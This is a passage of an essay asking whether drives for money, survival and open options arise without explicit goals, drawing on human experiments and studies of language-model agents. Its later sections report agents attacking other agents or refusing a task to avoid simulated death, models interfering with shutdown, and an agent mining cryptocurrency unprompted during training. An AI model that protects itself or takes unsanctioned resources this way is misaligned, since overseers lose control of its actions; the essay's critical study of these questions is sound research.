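"Maximise options" is an explicit goal, because the programmer picked a quantity, decided how to measure it and told the program to maximise it. In a market with a known range, the easiest way to increase that quantity is to make money, so the instruction favours making money even if the narrator of the Entropica video is right that nobody told the program to do so.

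Buying at 10, like keeping the pole upright, is an intermediate aim that nobody specified. But the instruction is less open-ended than it sounds, because the program's author had to choose between dollars and log-dollars before the program could act on it, and the two lead to quite different trading.

We can also ask how goal-directed the trading looks to somebody who hasn't seen the instruction. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues developed a measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict it. They model an agent that pursues a given goal with some level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible, then choose the skill level that best fits the observed behaviour. The score is how much better this model predicts the agent's actions than assuming it picks them at random.

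In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. A random guess gives each direction a probability of 1/2, whose logarithm is −0.69. The best prediction based on the mouse wanting cheese gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the mouse does is −0.50. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

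The same arithmetic applies to a trader that sees a price of 10 or 20 equally often and can either buy or sell. If it makes the profitable choice 80 percent of the time, it scores 0.19 for wanting money and exactly the same for wanting to be able to buy more apples. The scores match because the number of options in the apple shop is always the number of coins plus one, and MacDermott and colleagues proved that adding a constant to a goal doesn't change the score. So in this market we can't use the measure to tell whether the trader wants money or options.

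One of their theorems gives a further reason why it is hard to identify an agent's final goal from its behaviour. If an agent's actions can affect its final goal only through something intermediate, its behaviour looks at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate thing as towards the final goal. Suppose a trader wants money only to visit her sister, and her trades affect the visit only by changing how much money she has. Her trading then gives at least as much evidence that she wants money as that she wants to see her sister.

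The score also depends on what the observer looks at. If we allow goals about a program's own actions, any program that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score, since we can always say that it wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the system's actions out of the goals considered. An occupancy-seeker that is rich and in no danger would then tend to score close to zero, because it picks its actions almost at random. When it is nearly broke, it has to act more predictably, so its score rises even though its objective has not changed.

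In a simulated grid world, they also found that behaviour gave less evidence of a goal when the goal was easier to achieve, because more behaviours then do well. A stock that is sure to return to its range is easy to trade in this sense.

A stock with no drift and no range would be a better test. Every strategy would then give the same expected wealth, so assuming that the trader maximizes expected wealth wouldn't help predict what it will do, and its score for that goal would be zero. If a trader with a ten-year horizon that measures its futures in dollars still borrows to hold about twice its wealth in the stock, it has a goal other than profit.

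## What people and AI agents do when not told to survive or earn

A trader that cared only about its options would pay to keep them open even when it expected to lose money. People sometimes do this too. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) gave each player of a computer game three doors and a budget of 50 or 100 clicks. Clicking on a door took the player into a room, where each further click paid a few cents at random. Moving to another room used a click and paid nothing.

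For some players, all three doors stayed available. For the others, each click shrank the doors they weren't using by a fifteenth of their original width, so a door disappeared permanently after 15 clicks in a row elsewhere. A single click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

In the first experiment, 157 players each had 100 clicks, and every room paid an average of 3 cents a click, so the most profitable plan was to pick a room and stay there. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms an average of 16.7 times and gave up about 14 percent of what they could have earned. The other players averaged 7.5 switches and gave up 8 percent. Switching after every seventh click would have kept all three doors open for the whole game with about 14 switches, fewer than the average player with vanishing doors made.

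Some of this switching may have been sensible, because the players had to find out what the rooms paid. In a second experiment, with 105 players, Shin and Ariely let some people practise first and told others that all the rooms paid the same on average. Both groups switched somewhat less, but the threat of losing a door still made people switch more. In a third experiment, with 86 players, some had to pay 3 cents per switch. Across players with and without the fee, the threat raised the average number of switches from 5.4 to 13.3. Shin and Ariely say that the fee doubled the cost of switching, but according to their table of payoffs, the average click in this experiment earned 10 cents, so the fee raised the cost by less than a third.

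Shin and Ariely told the players to earn as much as possible. If the players had treated options only as a means to that goal, they would have let the extra doors disappear. Kreps's diner wants a longer menu because he doesn't know what he will feel like eating, but that reason doesn't apply to these players, who wanted money throughout the game.

The last experiment suggests that the players weren't really seeking options either. The three rooms now paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average, and some of the 91 could bring back a vanished door by clicking on a box.

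| What happened to neglected doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stayed available | 6.1 |
| They vanished for good | 12.8 |
| They vanished, and restoring one was free | 10.4 |
| They vanished, and restoring one cost 6 cents | 13.0 |
| They vanished, and restoring one cost 30 cents | 12.1 |

When restoring a door was free, a vanished door was as easy to use as one that had never shrunk. A player who cared only about what she could still do would have ignored the shrinking, but these players switched doors much more than those whose doors didn't shrink. Shin and Ariely concluded that people mainly disliked seeing a door disappear. With about 18 players in each group, the experiment can't rule out that free restoration reduced switching a little. Only the players with shrinking doors read instructions on how to keep them open, which may have suggested that they should. Still,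 a dislike of losing things explains these results better than a drive to keep options open does.

### Making things that lead to more things

The players in the door game were protecting options they already had. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied people who could create new ones. Players of Little Alchemy 2 start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two elements at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything, and the game has 720 elements in all. It offers no outside reward. The researchers analysed more than four million attempts by 29,493 players, who found an average of 51 elements each.

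The researchers called an element empowering if it could lead to many others, which is simpler than measuring empowerment in bits. Life and clay make a human, which leads to 83 further elements, while life and space make an alien, which leads to one. Players don't know the recipes in advance, so the researchers trained a program on word meanings and some of the recipes to estimate what a player might expect from each combination.

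They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. In predicting players' choices, higher expected empowerment had a weight of 0.38, and a preference for elements they had used less often had a weight of 0.22. Players were also more likely to keep playing if they had recently made something empowering.

Players may have just wanted combinations that worked. A failed combination doesn't lead to anything, so players seeking success and players seeking empowerment will usually make the same choices. To separate the two motives, the researchers compared pairs of combinations that both worked or both failed. Empowerment, now calculated from the game's real recipes, still predicted players' choices, but with a weight of only 0.08.

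Brändle and colleagues also recruited 195 people for two smaller games with identical recipes. The first used ordinary names and pictures, while the second used scrambled pictures and invented names such as Flut and Nank. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 in the first game and slightly below zero in the second. People evidently need to know something about humans and aliens to guess which will be more useful, just as the stock trader needed to know the range of its stock.

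Nobody had told the players of the original game to seek options, so their choices are good evidence that people like things that open up further possibilities. But their choices fit the view that goals come first at least as well, because someone who wants to find as many elements as possible should also make the human before the alien. The people in the smaller game with ordinary names earned money for new elements, and they played much like the unpaid players, as we would expect if the unpaid players wanted new elements too. Brändle and colleagues add that players may set themselves goals, such as making a solar cell or chicken soup. Players can't die or go broke in the game, so it provides only indirect evidence about survival and wealth.

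### Why people want money

People work for money, but psychologists disagree about why. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, argue that the desire for money can't be an instinct. Money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for much genetic change, and people who grow up without it quickly take to it when they move somewhere that uses it.

Lea and Webley compare two explanations of why people want money. According to Tool Theory, people want it only because they can exchange it for other things. According to Drug Theory, money also sets off instincts that evolved for other purposes, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing sugar, or a male grayling butterfly courts a cardboard disc. Lea and Webley suggest that money sets off human instincts for trading and for playing with objects.

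Lea and Webley reviewed the research and concluded that Tool Theory alone does not explain all of people's behaviour with money, but that Tool Theory and Drug Theory together do. Some commentators doubted that money is an unusually strong motive or that it needs a biological explanation. Lea and Webley defended both assumptions in their reply.

According to Tool Theory, goals come first and people want money as a means to them. Drug Theory allows that people may want money for its own sake, but this doesn't support the origin claim, because a person could enjoy trading and handling coins without caring how many options she has.

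The shop with three goods could help separate these motives. Suppose a customer can work for coins, will visit only once and wants only the 2-coin good. If money is just a tool to her, she will stop working when she has two coins. If she wants options, she will keep working until she has ten, because ten coins are enough to buy any bundle. If money affects her like a drug, she may keep working even after she has ten.

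Some people may trade mainly for reasons other than money. Small investors often pick individual stocks, follow trends and try to time the market, which economists tend to regard as mistakes. Adra (2025), in *The Free Energy Principle in Financial Markets*, suggests that this behaviour helps them learn. The principle comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and holds roughly that living things act and perceive in ways that keep their expectations in line with the world. Buying a share tests an investor's beliefs, and the market soon gives her feedback she can use to correct them. On this reading, she trades partly to become less uncertain, and any money she loses is what she pays to learn.

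Adra's proposal needs testing against simpler explanations, such as overconfidence or the fun of gambling. An investor could get much of the same feedback for free by writing down her predictions and checking them a month later, so if she trades to learn, doing this should make her trade less. Wanting less uncertainty is also different from wanting more options. The trader that maximised path entropy borrowed money to hold a volatile share because the share made the trader's future harder to predict.

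### Language models in a world short of energy

A language model learns to continue text, most of it written by people, and its developer then trains it to be a useful assistant. If such a model protects itself, it may have worked out that its task requires this. It may be imitating how people in its training text react to danger. It may be carrying over to new situations a habit that its later training rewarded. Or it may have a drive to keep its options open.

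Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models in a simulated world resembling Sugarscape, an economic simulation. Each model controlled an agent on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and reaching an energy source gave the agent 50. In some versions, agents could also reproduce, share energy or attack one another. In the prompt, the researchers didn't tell the agents to survive, but they did tell them that they would die if their energy ran out and that they could kill other agents to take their energy.

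When alone, an agent controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. This surplus may not show a tendency to gather wealth well beyond what survival requires, because the prompt described little else worth doing, and a model without another task would probably have collected energy anyway.

In a harsher test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and nothing to collect. Masumori and Ikegami also ran a version that added one sentence to the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game."

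| Model | Trials with an attack, standard prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 percent | 17 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 percent | 0 |
| The other five models | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials with the standard prompt. Most models didn't fight for survival even when they were about to starve, although killing the other agent would have given them at most about 20 more steps.

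There is too little data to support Masumori and Ikegami's description of the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts. The published figures are consistent with six trials per model and prompt, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and one of six with the other. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in twelve.

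If the gap is real, it is evidence against a drive for options, because the extra sentence changed none of the rules and the agent could do the same things with either prompt. Imitation more easily explains why the wording would matter, but it doesn't clearly predict fewer attacks, since people often kill each other in games. Masumori and Ikegami trace the models' behaviour to human writing, which contains a lot of reasoning about how to stay alive.

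In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the route crossed poison and the prompt included a warning that an agent stepping on it would "die soon", these three models complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

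Means-end reasoning could explain the refusals, because a dead agent can't collect treasure and the warning didn't make clear whether the agent would live long enough to reach it. It would be better to tell the agent that it will get the treasure and die immediately afterwards. The behavior of the three models that always went ahead is harder to reconcile with a general survival instinct.

### Language models with nothing to do

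In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) put six models in a setting with no danger and told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten rounds, in which it could write to a memory and message a human operator. In seven of the 18 runs, the model gave itself a project, such as designing an algorithm based on ant trails. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

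No model asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after the session ended. Asking would have taken one message, and three of the models averaged more than five messages to the operator per run. A system with a strong drive to keep its options open would surely have asked for more capabilities.

The runs were short, though, and the models had no money to earn and no tools for acting on the outside world. The prompt also described the agents as "designed for continuous exploration", which may have steered them towards projects and reflection. Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from the models' training data and design. The consistent differences between models fit that explanation well. Developers may also have trained their models not to seek power.

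### Agents that had to pay their way

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) built the need to survive into six agents and reported on about twelve weeks of their activity. The agents had internet access, long-term memory and a way to make and receive payments. Each call to the underlying language model used up part of an agent's budget, and an agent that spent it all counted as dead.

The software's standard prompt told agents that they had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation or resources. In late April the researchers deleted this instruction and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. The agents then did much more on their own initiative. The researchers were also changing other things, and they accept that they can't separate spontaneous behaviour from the effect of the new description.

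None of the agents earned enough to live on. They started with a balance of $600, and from 9 May the researchers supported them with a basic income of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned was $5, on day 85, when a stranger bought a book of its essays. Another agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, which would be an odd use of a limited budget if its priority were survival. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model can be good at solving problems people give it but much worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep itself running.

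These agents needed money to keep running, and the prompt gave them a living creature to imitate. Those two facts are enough to explain why they tried to earn, without a drive to keep options open. Language models told to trade or run a shop for profit are even less useful for testing the origin claim because, like the models in the coin game, they start with an explicit goal.

ROME, an AI agent from Alibaba, mined cryptocurrency during training without being told to, according to its technical report. In other tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though critics attribute this to ambiguous instructions. The mining may be a by-product of training, in which a system tries many actions and some become habits. A model that treats finishing its task as required has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing.

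### What a better experiment would change

An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by putting a language model in a world like Masumori and Ikegami's, giving it a task it can complete only by staying alive, and then changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If it protects itself to do its task | If it is imitating people | If it wants open options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the task | It stops | It continues | It continues |
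| Replace "die", "kill" and "energy" with invented words but keep the rules | It continues | It does so much less | It continues |
| Leave survivors nothing to do except wait | It continues only if waiting helps with the task | It continues | It stops |

Changing the words resembles Brändle and colleagues' use of scrambled pictures and invented names, so the experimenter would have to explain the rules fully and check that the model could apply them. Otherwise it might stop protecting itself only because the new words no longer identified what was dangerous. To look for by-products of training, she could repeat the tests on the same model before and after its developer trained it to complete tasks.

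To test for wealth-seeking, she could let the model trade for coins to spend in the shop, without mentioning profit. A model that acts to keep its options open should stop trading at ten coins if it can visit the shop only once, and at 20 if the shop restocks overnight and it can return. A model imitating a human trader would probably keep trading past these amounts in both cases.

Even a clear preference for options in a language model wouldn't establish the origin claim, because the model has learned from text by people who had goals. A proper test would need a system that had learned from no human text and whose only objective was to keep its options open, like some of the simulated robots. It would also need a world in which money was one useful thing among many, so that the designers hadn't already made getting rich the easiest way to gain options.
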